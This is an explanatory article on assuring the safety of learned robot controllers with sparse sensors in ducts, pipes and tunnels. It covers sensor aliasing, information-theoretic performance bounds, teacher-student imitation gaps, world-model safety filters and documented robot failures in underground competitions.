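# Safety assurance for learned robot control with few sensors in confined spaces

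## Learned control, few sensors and tight spaces

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence others can check, that a machine will not cause unacceptable harm under stated conditions. Engineers can fence off a factory robot and read the program that moves its arm. These methods help little with a small robot that crawls or flies through a duct, pipe or tunnel, steers by a neural network, and senses the walls through a few range readings or one small camera. The network has no readable program, the sensors miss much of what surrounds the robot, and the walls are too close for a fence or a wide safety margin.

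### How a robot learns to steer

A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. In a learned robot, the policy is usually a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes small policies trained for the Turtlebot 3, a low-cost wheeled robot common in research. The network has nine inputs: seven distances measured by laser beams, plus the direction and distance of the target. Two layers of 16 units process these inputs, and three outputs represent the possible actions: move forward, turn left and turn right. The policy has 483 stored numbers: 448 weights, one for each connection, and 35 constants, one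 added to the sum at each of the 32 units and three outputs.

Nobody picks those numbers by hand. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions, usually in simulation, and after each step a formula written by the engineers gives it a score, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the total reward that the policy can expect over time, with later rewards typically counting for less. Amir and colleagues used this formula:

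reward = 3 × (previous distance to target − present distance to target) − 0.001

The robot received points for getting closer to the target and lost a small amount at every step, which encouraged speed. Reaching the target added 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracted 1. The collision penalty equaled the reward for a third of a unit of progress. A collision also ended the run, and with it the chance of further reward, but training still weighed the penalty against the other rewards and penalties.

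Imitation learning uses examples instead of a score. A teacher, either a person or another program, supplies the right action for each situation, and the student network is trained to match it. In *Robot Squid Game*, Raj, Das and Xiao (2026) combined reinforcement learning and imitation learning for a four-legged robot in narrow tunnels. They first used reinforcement learning in simulation to train four teachers, one for each tunnel shape. The teachers received information that only a simulator can provide, such as exact details of the surroundings. A single student then attempted all the tunnels using only coarse depth images of 64 by 48 pixels and the robot's own measurements of its joints and motion. In each situation the student reached, the teacher for that tunnel supplied the action it would have taken, and the student trained on these corrections. The examples therefore included awkward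 situations that a competent teacher would never have entered.

In ten trials per tunnel on the real robot, the student succeeded in seven runs through a circular tunnel 40 cm across, eight through a tunnel with a gap along the middle of its floor, and six through a triangular tunnel with a sloping floor. A run counted as a success if the robot covered at least 80% of the tunnel without outside help. These are good results for a hard task, but two to four of the ten runs in each tunnel failed, in a laboratory where someone could reach in.

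Neither training method produces a description of what the robot will do. None of the 483 numbers in the Turtlebot policy corresponds to a rule such as "do not drive forward when the middle beam measures 20 centimetres". If the policy does behave that way, it does so through the combined effect of many weights. A hand-written controller can instead use a formula that an engineer can check. For example, the controller in *Low-Cost Underwater In-Pipe Centering and Inspection Using a Minimal-Sensing Robot* (Jakkala and O'Kane, 2026) uses school geometry to calculate the centre of a flooded pipe from two sonar distances, then steers the vehicle towards it.

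Learned policies have problems besides weights that are hard to read. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out that these policies cope badly with situations unlike their training and that inputs chosen to mislead them can cause errors. Rewards and demonstrations are also poor ways to specify the intended behavior. A policy may collect reward in a way its designers never intended, and an imitator may fit its examples too closely to handle anything else. A policy with a high success rate can still be unsafe. Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 policies that had succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts, and 752 of them would still drive into an obstacle in some situation where they could have turned instead.

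### State and observation

The state is the true situation of the robot and its surroundings, including the robot's position and speed, the location of every wall and obstacle, and how slippery the floor is. The observation is the set of sensor readings the policy receives at one moment. For the Turtlebot, the observation consists only of the nine numbers.

The seven beams fan out over the front half of the robot, from hard left to hard right, spaced 30 degrees apart, and each reaches one metre. The tips of neighbouring beams are about 52 cm apart, and the gap is still about 26 cm at half a metre, so a table leg fits easily between them. No beam points backwards, and a wall 1.2 metres ahead produces the same reading as an empty hall. So a robot with a table leg in the gap and a robot on a clear floor can receive the same nine numbers. A policy that depends only on those numbers must choose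 the same action in both places, even if moving forward is right in one and wrong in the other.

Specialists call such a task partially observable, meaning that the observation does not fully determine the state. Amir and colleagues describe navigation without a map this way, since the robot has only local readings and the relative position of its target. Papers on reinforcement learning, including theirs, often use "state" for the observation itself, which can obscure the gap between the actual state and what the sensors measure. Memory narrows that gap somewhat. The student network of Raj and colleagues retains information from earlier images, so an edge that has left the picture can still influence the next step, provided that the camera captured it earlier.

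### Why a robot has so few sensors

Minimal sensing means sensing so sparse, short-ranged or noisy that situations needing different actions can look alike. The most obvious causes are money, weight and power. *Saranga* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that measures 16 cm corner to corner, weighs 460 grams, costs 400 dollars and avoids obstacles with two ultrasound sensors that together draw 1.2 milliwatts. The commercial autonomous drones it is compared with weigh about two kilograms, cost between 5,500 and 15,000 dollars, and use 20 watts or more for sensing. They see better but cannot fit into gaps that the small drone can enter. Saving sensor power matters less here than the comparison suggests, because hovering alone takes over 100 watts. The researchers expect a real benefit only on a smaller drone.

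A robot's own machinery can also spoil its readings. Propellers give off ultrasound, and Velmurugan and colleagues found that at hovering thrust this noise was stronger than the echo from a 6 cm thick pole one metre away. They fitted a foam shield and trained a neural network to pick out the echoes. The network only cleans up the signal, and a hand-tuned rule steers the robot away from obstacles. In the flooded pipe, magnetic interference from the thrusters made the compass useless, so the vehicle had no absolute heading. Adding sensors does not always help, because two sonars or lasers of the same kind can pick up each other's pulses.

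The surroundings also limit sensing. Cameras fail in murky water, and radiation damages electronics. When Velmurugan and colleagues compared sensors on an obstacle one metre away, their laser scanner failed completely on glass, transparent film and a matte black sheet, while their radar missed a thin plastic film. Ultrasound detected all of these, but the drone uses it only out to 1.66 metres. Readings can also be infrequent. The rotating sonar in the pipe takes about 4.5 seconds for a full turn, so part of its picture is always several seconds old.

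A robot can also end up with few sensors because some of them fail. For example, dust on lenses and broken cables could leave it with two working range sensors and a policy that learned to steer with eight. A safety claim should address this case separately, because nobody designed or trained the robot for it.

### What makes a space confined

OSHA's *Confined Spaces*, a page from the US workplace-safety regulator, defines a confined space as one that is large enough for a worker to enter, has limited ways in or out, and is not meant for people to stay in continuously. Its examples include tanks, silos, tunnels, ductwork and pipelines. Robots need a different definition, because many of the relevant spaces are too small for a worker to enter, and a warehouse aisle that a person can easily leave can trap a vehicle that nearly fills it.

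Three features of a confined space matter for a robot: clearance, escape routes, and access for people and radio signals. Clearance is best judged relative to the robot's size. A tracked robot can hardly turn round in a passage less than about twice its width, so it must back out, and the seven-beam Turtlebot would do so with no sensor facing the way it was going. In a pipe, a robot that meets an obstacle can only stop or reverse, because it has no room to go around it as it could in a hall. If a robot jams fifty metres into a culvert, an operator may be unable to reach it or even to learn that it has jammed.

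Rubble combines all of these. In Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*, the rescue-robotics researcher Robin Murphy described smoky passages, one to two feet across at best, with no room for laser scanners or for turning. She told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that an operator also needs to know how steep and twisting a passage is. In her account, extra room can also be a problem, because a snake robot that moves by pushing against the walls is helpless in a wide space.

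### Where such robots work

The main use is inspecting ducts, pipes and tanks, which need regular checks but are dangerous or impossible for a person to enter. Jakkala and O'Kane tested their vehicle in a submerged flexible pipe 46 cm across, where it stayed near the centre and completed the traverse despite currents and dents.

Nuclear sites are a second use, and small robots already work there. In March 2026 the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant flew drones weighing 95 grams inside the containment vessel of its damaged Unit 3 reactor. They took the first pictures of the bottom of a pressure vessel at the plant since the 2011 meltdown, which show a hole and what is probably melted fuel hanging down, according to Associated Press' *Drone video from inside a Fukushima reactor shows a hole* (2026). The Japan News' *Inspection via Micro-Drones Begins at Fukushima No. 1 Nuclear Plant* (2026)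 reports that the drones were custom-built and that equipment trouble had delayed the mission from December. People flew the drones by remote control, one at a time.

Of these machines, only the four-legged robot chose its movements by a learned policy, and it did so in a test tunnel built from one-metre segments. The Fukushima drones had human pilots, the pipe vehicle had a hand-written controller, and the ultrasound drone followed a hand-tuned rule whose input passed through a learned filter. Other work is at a similar or earlier stage. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025) describes a drone that learned to fly through curved tubes in simulation. There is therefore still time to work out how to assure such policies before operators depend on them in places that nobody can reach.

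### What an engineer has to show

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation is checking that those requirements fit the real use and surroundings. (Manganaris and colleagues use "validation" differently, for methods that give weaker guarantees than proof, such as searching for an input that makes the system fail.) A system can be verified and still fail validation. For example, Jakkala and O'Kane model the flooded pipe as a straight cylinder of known radius. Even if an engineer proved that the controller keeps the robot from touching the wall of such a cylinder, the robot could still hit something in a real culvert, because real culverts have bends, joints, corrugations and sediment, as Jakkala and O'Kane point out. Assurance includes both verification and validation, along with the argument that connects the evidence to the claim that the robot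 is safe enough to use.

The requirements themselves come in two kinds. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually does. For the Turtlebot, avoiding collisions is the safety property and reaching the target is the liveness property. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, in which □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

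□ ¬collision  and  ◇ target

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the first formula but fails the second. A recording that ends in a crash proves that the robot broke the safety property, but no finite recording can prove by itself that the robot will never arrive, since it might still arrive later. Because of this problem, Amir and colleagues checked only whether the robot can get stuck turning left and right on the spot forever, a narrower property that they could check. The two kinds of property are harder to separate in a confined space, because a robot that stops for good inside a pipe has failed at its task and may also have blocked the pipe.

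Learned control, minimal sensing and confinement are each manageable alone, largely because a remedy is available when the other two are absent. In open air, a drone with poor sensors can fly slowly and stay well clear of obstacles. In a tight pipe, good sensors can detect the wall in time for the robot to correct a mistake. If a robot has few sensors but follows a hand-written rule, an engineer can at least work out which readings lead to which action. When all three are combined, the robot has no room to stay clear of obstacles, its sensors may never reveal an error, and nobody can tell from the policy what it will do when they don't. The ultrasound drone shows how little time there is to react, even without a learned policy. It detected thin poles only within 40 cm, which at one metre per second leaves 0.4 seconds, or about six steering commands. Where poles stood less than half a metre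 apart, it could dodge one sideways and hit its tail on another that it had just passed and that its forward-facing sensors no longer covered.

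## What a robot with few sensors can know

More training cannot teach the Turtlebot to avoid a table leg that stands between its laser beams, because the robot's observations contain no information about the leg. Researchers can calculate how much such gaps in sensing limit any policy, and they have several ways to narrow the gaps.

### Aliasing

Let s be the state and g(s) the observation the sensors produce in it. Two different states s and s′ are aliased if g(s) = g(s′). A policy π computes its action from the observation alone, so it chooses the same action, π(g(s)) = π(g(s′)), in both. If no single action is right in both states, the policy errs in at least one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves the same statement for any component that judges actions from a compressed observation.

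Suppose a robot in a duct has one range sensor, pointing straight ahead. In one state, a broken bracket 30 cm ahead juts out from the left wall past the middle of the duct, so the robot must pass on the right. In the other state, the bracket juts out from the right wall, so the robot must pass on the left. The sensor reads 30 cm either way. A policy that always steers right gets past the first bracket and hits the second. Choosing at random does not solve the problem. If the policy steers right with probability p, it succeeds with probability p in the first state and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1 whatever value of p training produces, so in at least one of the two states the robot fails at least half the time.

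Aliasing does no harm when one action suits both states. Stopping keeps the robot off the bracket in either case, so it satisfies the safety property, but the robot then never reaches its target. Whether aliasing matters therefore depends on the available actions. A drone in the open could climb over the obstacle whichever side it was on, but a confined space removes some of these options.

Real sensors are noisy, so each state usually produces a spread of readings that overlaps with the spreads from other states. Engineers then need to know how much they can learn about the state from a reading, on average.

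### A limit that holds for every policy

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives an upper bound on the average reward that a robot can earn with given sensors. The bound applies to every policy, regardless of its size or how engineers build it. The paper scales the reward r to lie between 0 and 1 and combines two quantities to get the bound.

The first quantity, B, is the best average reward without sensing, which a robot earns by always taking the one action that works best on average:

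B = max over actions a of E[r(s, a)]

Here E means the average over all the states in which the robot might find itself. The other quantity, I, is the mutual information between observation and state, or how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state:

I = E[ln(p(o | s) / p(o))]

In this formula, p(o | s) is the probability of observation o in state s, and p(o) is its probability averaged over all states. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers carries ln 2 nats, or about 0.69.

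To combine the two, Majumdar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two yes-or-no events with probabilities p and q it is

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The bound for a single decision is then

best achievable reward ≤ the largest p between 0 and 1 for which kl(p‖B) ≤ I

To see why, imagine a broken robot whose readings come from a different, randomly chosen scene. The readings are useless, so its average reward is at most B. A working robot differs only in that its readings come from the scene it is in, and I measures how much difference that makes. If I is small, everything about the working robot, including its success rate, is close to the broken robot's.

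The bracket in the duct makes a simple test. Let it be on the left or the right with equal chance, and give the robot a sensor that reports the side but is wrong 10% of the time. Without sensing, the robot succeeds half the time, so B = 0.5. Before the reading the uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Afterwards it is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats, so I is about 0.368 nats. Since

kl(0.9‖0.5) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368

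no policy can succeed more than 90% of the time. The obvious policy of believing the sensor succeeds exactly that often. With the forward range sensor, which reads 30 cm in both states, I is zero and the bound falls back to 0.5.

Majumdar and colleagues also applied the bound to a simulated robot with a depth sensor. Six cylindrical obstacles stood at random positions about a metre ahead, and the robot had to choose one of ten paths from a single noisy measurement. The reward was 1 for a path without a collision and 0 otherwise, so the average reward was the probability of getting through. Each ray of the sensor missed an obstacle 5% of the time and otherwise gave the distance with a standard error of 0.3 metres. With five rays, no policy can get through more than 79% of the time. This limit holds with 95% confidence, because the researchers estimated B and I from random samples. A neural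 network that they trained with 50 rays got through about 86% of the time. Five rays are therefore worse than 50 for this task, and no training method can reverse that. A learned policy with a sensor range of 1.5 metres also did better than any policy could with a range of 0.9 metres.

A robot can earn a high reward without sensing. In another of their examples, a robot starts somewhere in a row of five cells, with the goal in the third and lava in the fifth. The actions "left, right, right" bring it to the goal from every starting cell except the lava, because a wall stops it at the left end and it stays at the goal once it arrives. A tight space can help in the same way, since a robot that pushes gently against the closed end of a pipe knows where it is.

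For tasks with many steps, Majumdar and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step, they compute the reward a robot could get if it chose its current action without using its sensors, then used them for every later action. The information in the current sensor reading limits how much the robot could increase that reward by using the reading. The resulting bound also applies to policies that remember all earlier readings.

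The bound's main limitation is that it needs a known distribution of surroundings, and hardly anyone has counted how often each kind of obstruction occurs in real culverts. A low bound rules a sensor out, but a high bound does not show that the sensor is good enough. For example, if 90% of brackets are on the left, a robot that always steers right succeeds 90% of the time without sensing. The sensor that is wrong 10% of the time cannot improve on that, yet the formula gives a bound of 1. An average success rate can also hide complete failure in some surroundings, since the robot that always steers right hits every bracket on the right.

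The calculation also requires a finite list of actions and an accurate model of the sensor's errors. Dust on a lens would make that model inaccurate. Long tasks take a lot of computation because the method goes through every possible sequence of actions.

### Remembering past readings

A robot can combine several readings. If the sensor in the bracket example makes independent errors, a majority vote over three readings is right 97.2% of the time. Two readings are no more accurate than one, because the robot has to guess when they disagree. But if the sensor misreads this particular bracket because of its shape, it will probably keep misreading it, however many readings the robot takes.

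Memory helps most with things the robot has sensed but can no longer sense. The ultrasound drone that hit its tail on a pole it had just passed could in principle have remembered the pole. A robot can also use memory to infer hidden properties of itself or its surroundings from their effects. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, in which a policy uses past observations to infer physical properties that the simulator varies between runs.

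How much a robot can learn about its current state from past sensor readings depends on how predictably it moves. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which each reading identifies the state, except with a small probability δ, when it may be anything. If the robot's movements are deterministic, uncertainty about the state shrinks exponentially as readings accumulate. If they are random, uncertainty can persist however many readings the robot remembers. In the extreme case, every step scrambles the state completely, so old readings carry no information about the present. A robot whose wheels slip unpredictably on a dusty duct floor falls between the deterministic and completely scrambled cases.

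The same analysis shows how long a memory the robot needs by bounding how much less the last few readings reveal than the whole history. For δ below 1/8, each extra reading multiplies this bound by √(8δ), which is about 0.28 for δ = 0.01, so a handful of readings does nearly as well as the full history. Even the full history may leave the robot in doubt. The model also assumes that a single reading usually settles the state, which is not true with minimal sensing. The results offer no comparable assurance for a robot whose sensors reach one metre, because it may drive for a long time through stretches of tunnel that all look the same.

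### Moving in order to see

A robot can also act to get a better reading. If the Turtlebot turns 15 degrees, its beams point where the gaps between them were, and they may detect a table leg they had missed.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a classic puzzle to show what such an action is worth. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Opening the correct door earns a reward of 1, and opening the other earns nothing. Listening first reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 0.1. A player who guesses earns 0.5 on average, while one who listens first earns 0.9. Listening would be worthwhile with any penalty below 0.5. An imperfect reading lowers that limit, to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time.

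In a duct, moving to gather more information carries risk, because the robot moves while it still cannot tell which of several states it is in. The movement therefore has to be safe in all of them. A vehicle that nearly fills a pipe cannot turn to look around. It can creep forward for a closer reading, but this leaves it less distance in which to stop.

Reinforcement learning can in principle teach a robot to look around when this is useful, because the reward for the whole run reflects the benefit. A robot cannot learn this by imitating a teacher that already has the full state, since such a teacher does not need to look around and so does not demonstrate it.

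### Learning from a teacher that has the full state

The narrow-tunnel quadruped learned from teachers of this kind, in a method that Raj and colleagues call SQUID. Each teacher's inputs included a map that gave floor heights at 108 points around the robot but did not show the ceiling. According to Raj and colleagues, a teacher could estimate the ceiling from the floor because it encountered only one shape of tunnel. The student had to handle all four shapes. Floor heights alone were not enough for this, because similar floors can lie under different ceilings, so the student needed the depth camera to tell the ceilings apart.

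Success in their tests depended heavily on the training conditions. The full method succeeded 70% of the time. A student that learned only from the circular-tunnel teacher succeeded 35% of the time, and one that trained in tunnels of fixed shape succeeded 39% of the time. When the researchers also gave the teachers a map of the ceiling, training failed to settle on a stable way of walking and success fell to 19%, so extra information does not always make a better teacher. These comparisons varied the training, so they don't show how many of the student's failures came from information its sensors lacked. The tunnels also contained no debris or tight turns, where a forward-facing camera would miss more.

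The main weakness of teacher-student training is that the student may be unable to reproduce what the teacher does. *RAIL* (2026) and other papers call this the imitation gap. In the bracket example, a teacher with the full state steers right in one state and left in the other. The student reads 30 cm both times and receives contradictory corrections. If training minimizes the squared difference between the student's steering angle and the teacher's, the student learns the average of the teacher's two angles and drives straight into the bracket. More corrections do not help, because they contradict each other in the same way.

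A student trained by imitation also doesn't learn how much each outcome matters. Li and colleagues change the tiger puzzle so that listening is impossible and the left door, when correct, earns 2 instead of 1. The teacher still opens the correct door every time. The student copies it by choosing left and right equally often, which earns 0.75 on average. Always choosing left would earn an average of 1. Similarly, if hitting a bracket on the right would only scratch the robot but hitting one on the left would wedge it in the duct, a student that only copies actions would ignore the difference.

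Several methods try to close the gap. According to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), engineers often train the student further with reinforcement learning, so that it also learns from the reward. That paper and *RAIL* instead restrict the teacher, while it trains, to information that the student can also obtain. Li and colleagues train the teacher and student together and repeatedly pull the teacher back towards behavior that the student can copy. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives the student a memory and a plan prepared from the full state before the task begins. Building drawings could provide such a plan for a duct robot if the duct still matches them.

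Song and colleagues tested when imitation is worth using. In simulated walking tasks without motor noise, students that received corrections from a teacher performed best and learned faster than policies trained by reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers added random errors to the motor commands, reinforcement learning overtook imitation at the higher noise levels. Giving the students more past images did not help, but they did better when their teacher had trained with more motor noise than the task contained. The researchers attribute this to such a teacher acting similarly in similar states, so that confusing two of them does less harm. In a tunnel, a teacher that stays near the middle would probably be easier to copy than one that passes close to each obstacle.

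All these methods can bring a student closer to the best policy for its sensors, but none can take it beyond the bound of Majumdar and colleagues.

### Whether learned world models represent hidden hazards

Some robots predict the result of an action before taking it. They use a world model, a neural network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how the latent will change. With a traditional estimator, an engineer chooses which quantities to track, such as temperature, so the robot can at least flag when its estimate of one is uncertain. A world model learns what to track from data and may leave out a hazard entirely.

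Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a robot arm on two cooking tasks. In one, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions, decided when to lift. With a colour camera and an infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the robot cannot tell from its observations whether the situation is already dangerous.

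They measured the gap with mutual information. They labelled each moment safe or unsafe and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the encoded observation. The classifier's performance gives an estimate of the fraction of uncertainty about the label that the observation removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For the wax, the colour camera scored 0.221, the infrared camera 0.801 and both together 0.853. The difference between the cameras would have looked much smaller if measured by accuracy, which was 87% with the colour camera and 97% with infrared. The estimate is a lower bound, so a low score can also mean that the classifier was too simple to find the information. Ruling a sensor out, as Majumdar and colleagues do, requires an upper bound on the information.

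The other task showed a prediction gap, in which the robot can recognize a failure once it happens but cannot predict it. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The colour camera scored 0.962 on the information test, because spilled rice is easy to see. Yet in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once. A sensor can therefore score highly for detecting present danger without giving the robot enough warning. A duct robot that recognizes a collision only after touching the wall has the same problem.

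Both gaps had partial remedies. For the wax, the researchers trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the colour images contained little information about temperature, with a score of 0.15, so this filter lifted the pan earlier and at more scattered temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

For the rice, the researchers lowered the predicted risk at which the robot would refuse to pour, aiming to let through about 12% of the dangerous movements. Both versions then spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, when pouring was harmless, the version with touch sensing poured in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. Refusing safe movements does little harm at a kitchen counter, but a robot that refuses most of them inside a pipe may be unable to get out.

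Mootz and colleagues followed up this work with a case in which the sensors captured the hazard but the world model lost it. In a simulated maze, a ball had to avoid a block visible in the camera images. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent could not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. With safety labels added to the world model's training, the filter distinguished 10% of pairs, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels distinguished 86%. Such an encoder can recover information that the world model drops, but only if the observation contains it.

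All three filters let through about 2% of dangerous actions overall, as their designers intended. But the overall rate hid a difference between two of them in handling dangers caused by the block. The filter that used the original world model let through 15.3% of these dangers, compared with 2.9% for the filter with the separate encoder.

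## How learned robots fail in confined spaces

A robot in a duct can sense a hazard and still fail because it turns too late, loses track of its position or jams. Much of the public detail about such failures comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in a mine, an unfinished power plant and finally a Kentucky cavern. Teams sent in robots to find objects such as phones and backpacks, and several published accounts of what went wrong. Few of these robots used a learned policy to steer, but their failures are still relevant because dust, water, bends and lost radio links affect robots with any kind of controller.

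### Blind spots and bends

The simplest failure is hitting something in a blind spot, a region near the robot that no sensor covers. The ultrasound drone did this when its tail hit a pole it had just passed. A robot can also hit things because its model of its own shape is wrong. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes a tracked robot that turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all the radio relays it was carrying. The relays stuck out at the back, and the team had not added them to the model.

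Extra sensors reduce blind spots but do not eliminate the risk of collision. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes how the same team added two depth cameras to its drones because their laser scanner could not measure directly above or below. In the 2021 final, one of these drones still hit a metal rod sticking out of a tunnel wall. The paper lists that drone's safety clearance as 11 cm, compared with 40 cm for the other two. A small clearance lets a drone fit through narrow passages but leaves little room for error when something juts out.

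At a bend, a robot that looks straight ahead sees only the outer wall, so it must turn before it can see where it is going, and it must fly slowly enough to react to what it finds. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Flights inside Narrow Tunnels*, tested both requirements with a drone 40 cm across in flexible ducts 50 to 70 cm wide. The drone followed a hand-designed planner. Without the part of the planner that turned its cameras into the bend, the drone stopped at the first bend in all five flights. In another duct, the researchers kept that part but fixed the speed at 0.7 metres per second. The drone could not update its map in time and made an emergency stop at the first bend in all five flights. An older system that could neither turn its camera into the bend nor adjust its speed crashed at the first sharp turn every time. The complete planner completed every flight in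 both ducts.

### Sensors and position estimates that degrade

Dust, smoke, fog and reflective surfaces hide real objects and create false readings. A laser scanner can register a cloud of dust as a wall. At the power plant, drones taking off stirred up so much dust that the team's small six-legged robots could not navigate. Engineers can filter out false readings, but a filter that is too strong also removes real obstacles. In the dark, cameras depend on the robot's own lamps, and the sudden change of light at a tunnel entrance can make distances calculated from images inaccurate. Wang and colleagues therefore used laser-based depth cameras, and their drone crossed a dusty 20-metre vent pipe on a construction site.

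Some hazards produce no usable sensor reading. In the mine, one tracked robot got stuck in a small body of water that none of its sensors could detect. The team later tried stereo cameras, polarised light, car radar and sonar on a stream 5 cm deep in a cave, and none gave acceptable results. Slippery ground can also go undetected. *Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019) reports 10 to 15 missions with four-legged robots over four days. All the long missions ended with the robot falling on gravel, on a slippery surface or in a dip. The planner rated the ground by its slope, which does not show how much grip it offers. About half the missions also had a sensor failure, such as a laser scanner shutting down.

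A robot can lose track of its position in a featureless tunnel even when its sensors work perfectly. Without satellite positioning, a robot usually estimates its movement by matching each new scan or image to earlier ones. In a straight tunnel with smooth walls, a scan taken one metre further on looks the same, so the match does not show how far the robot has moved. Small errors then add up, which engineers call drift. In one mine run, a robot's position estimate was wrong by 10 metres after 200 metres of driving. The operator needed ten tries to report a phone the robot had found, because the map put the phone in the wrong place.

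If a robot with 10 cm of clearance relied only on a map with a 5% error to avoid the walls, it could use up that clearance within two metres. Fresh range readings solve this problem because they measure the distance to each wall directly. They do not help the robot determine its position along the tunnel, which it needs to find a branch or judge whether it has enough battery to return.

Drift can also add nonexistent obstacles to a robot's map. In the final, drift had corrupted the map of one of the three drones by the time it reached the start of a featureless corridor. The map showed every place it could fly to next as blocked, so the drone hovered until its battery ran out, more than 22 minutes after take-off.

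### Disturbed air and unfamiliar surroundings

In a duct, air from a drone's propellers rebounds off the walls and pushes the drone in directions that depend on its position. Martin, Guénard and colleagues (2024), in *Flying in air ducts*, measured these forces by using a robot arm to hold an 18 cm drone at 192 positions in a duct. In the upper half of a round duct, the air pulled the drone towards the side walls, and the steadiest position was below the centre. In a square duct, the centre was steadiest, but near the top the air pulled the drone up towards the ceiling.

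In a round duct 35 cm across, the drone has 8.5 cm of clearance on each side when centred. It often strayed almost 6 cm from its target, compared with at most 2 cm in open air, even though an external tracking system supplied its position. A wall pulls the drone more strongly as it gets closer, so a small error can quickly lead to a collision. Wang and colleagues had an experienced pilot fly a smaller commercial drone through their narrowest test duct, and it crashed before the first bend in all ten attempts.

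Qiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disturbance-Aware Flight for Aerial Robots in Narrow Space*, measured a vertical disturbance of 1.4 newtons near the floor (about 14% of the weight of their 1.05-kilogram drone), 1.3 near the ceiling and 0.5 in between. With an automatic controller that estimated the forces during flight, the drone completed several flights through three tunnels 60 cm wide without a failure. A pilot who tried two narrower commercial drones failed in all three tunnels.

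Flying too slowly can make a drone stray off course. Wang and colleagues flew a drone 125 times through a straight tunnel at speeds from 0.1 to 2.5 metres per second, and it strayed furthest at the lowest and highest speeds. A slow drone stays in the air it has disturbed, while a fast one exceeds what its motors and flight model can handle. Wang's planner therefore speeds up to escape the disturbed air, except near bends, whereas Qiang's slows down when the measured disturbance grows. Both worked in their own tests, so an engineer cannot assume that a lower speed is safer without testing the drone in the duct concerned.

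A learned policy can fail in a confined space if its training did not include the forces from disturbed air. In *Low-Latency Event-Based Velocimetry for Quadrotor Control in a Narrow Pipe*, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three policies for a drone in a pipe 38 cm across. The drone had to move sideways from 5 cm on one side of the centre to 4 cm on the other. The policy trained without disturbed air hit the wall in all five attempts. A second policy, trained with simulated disturbances, avoided the wall but overshot its target. A third, which also received live estimates of the disturbance, overshot by 71% less on average.

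The live estimates helped because the air's circulation lags behind the drone's position. When the drone crosses the centre, the air is still circulating in the old direction, so the drone can experience different forces at the same position. This is another case of aliasing, in which the airflow is the unseen part of the state. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's remedy works only in a laboratory because it needs smoke, a sheet of light and cameras installed at the pipe.

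Learned policies that navigate by camera have a similar problem with the shape of their surroundings. Zhang, Jiang and Chen (2026) point out in *SaferPath* that the training data for such policies often lack crowded and narrow places, and all the existing policies they tested failed in narrow corridors. Their system adjusts the path proposed by the network to avoid obstacles. If it finds no safe path, the robot stops and turns on the spot until it finds one, which a vehicle that nearly fills a pipe has no room to do.

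### Loops, jams and lost radio links

A robot can also fail without touching anything, by repeating the same movements. This can happen when one action leads to a sensor reading that triggers the opposite action, and Amir and colleagues proved that it does for some trained Turtlebot policies. It can also happen when two parts of the system issue conflicting commands. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a legged robot that a software bug kept sending home while its supervisor was ordering it to explore. The supervisor intervened more and more, and 54 minutes into the mission began setting every waypoint by hand. A robot can also end up in deadlock, where its controller permits no action that would change the situation, as happened to the drone trapped by its own map.

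Jamming occurs when the robot's body or wheels lose the freedom to move. At the power plant, a wheeled robot wrongly judged that it could cross a fallen beam and ended up balanced on its underside. Another robot bumped into it and tipped it free, then lost track of its own position when its rotating laser scanner stopped. A third robot wedged itself between two concrete blocks and stayed there.

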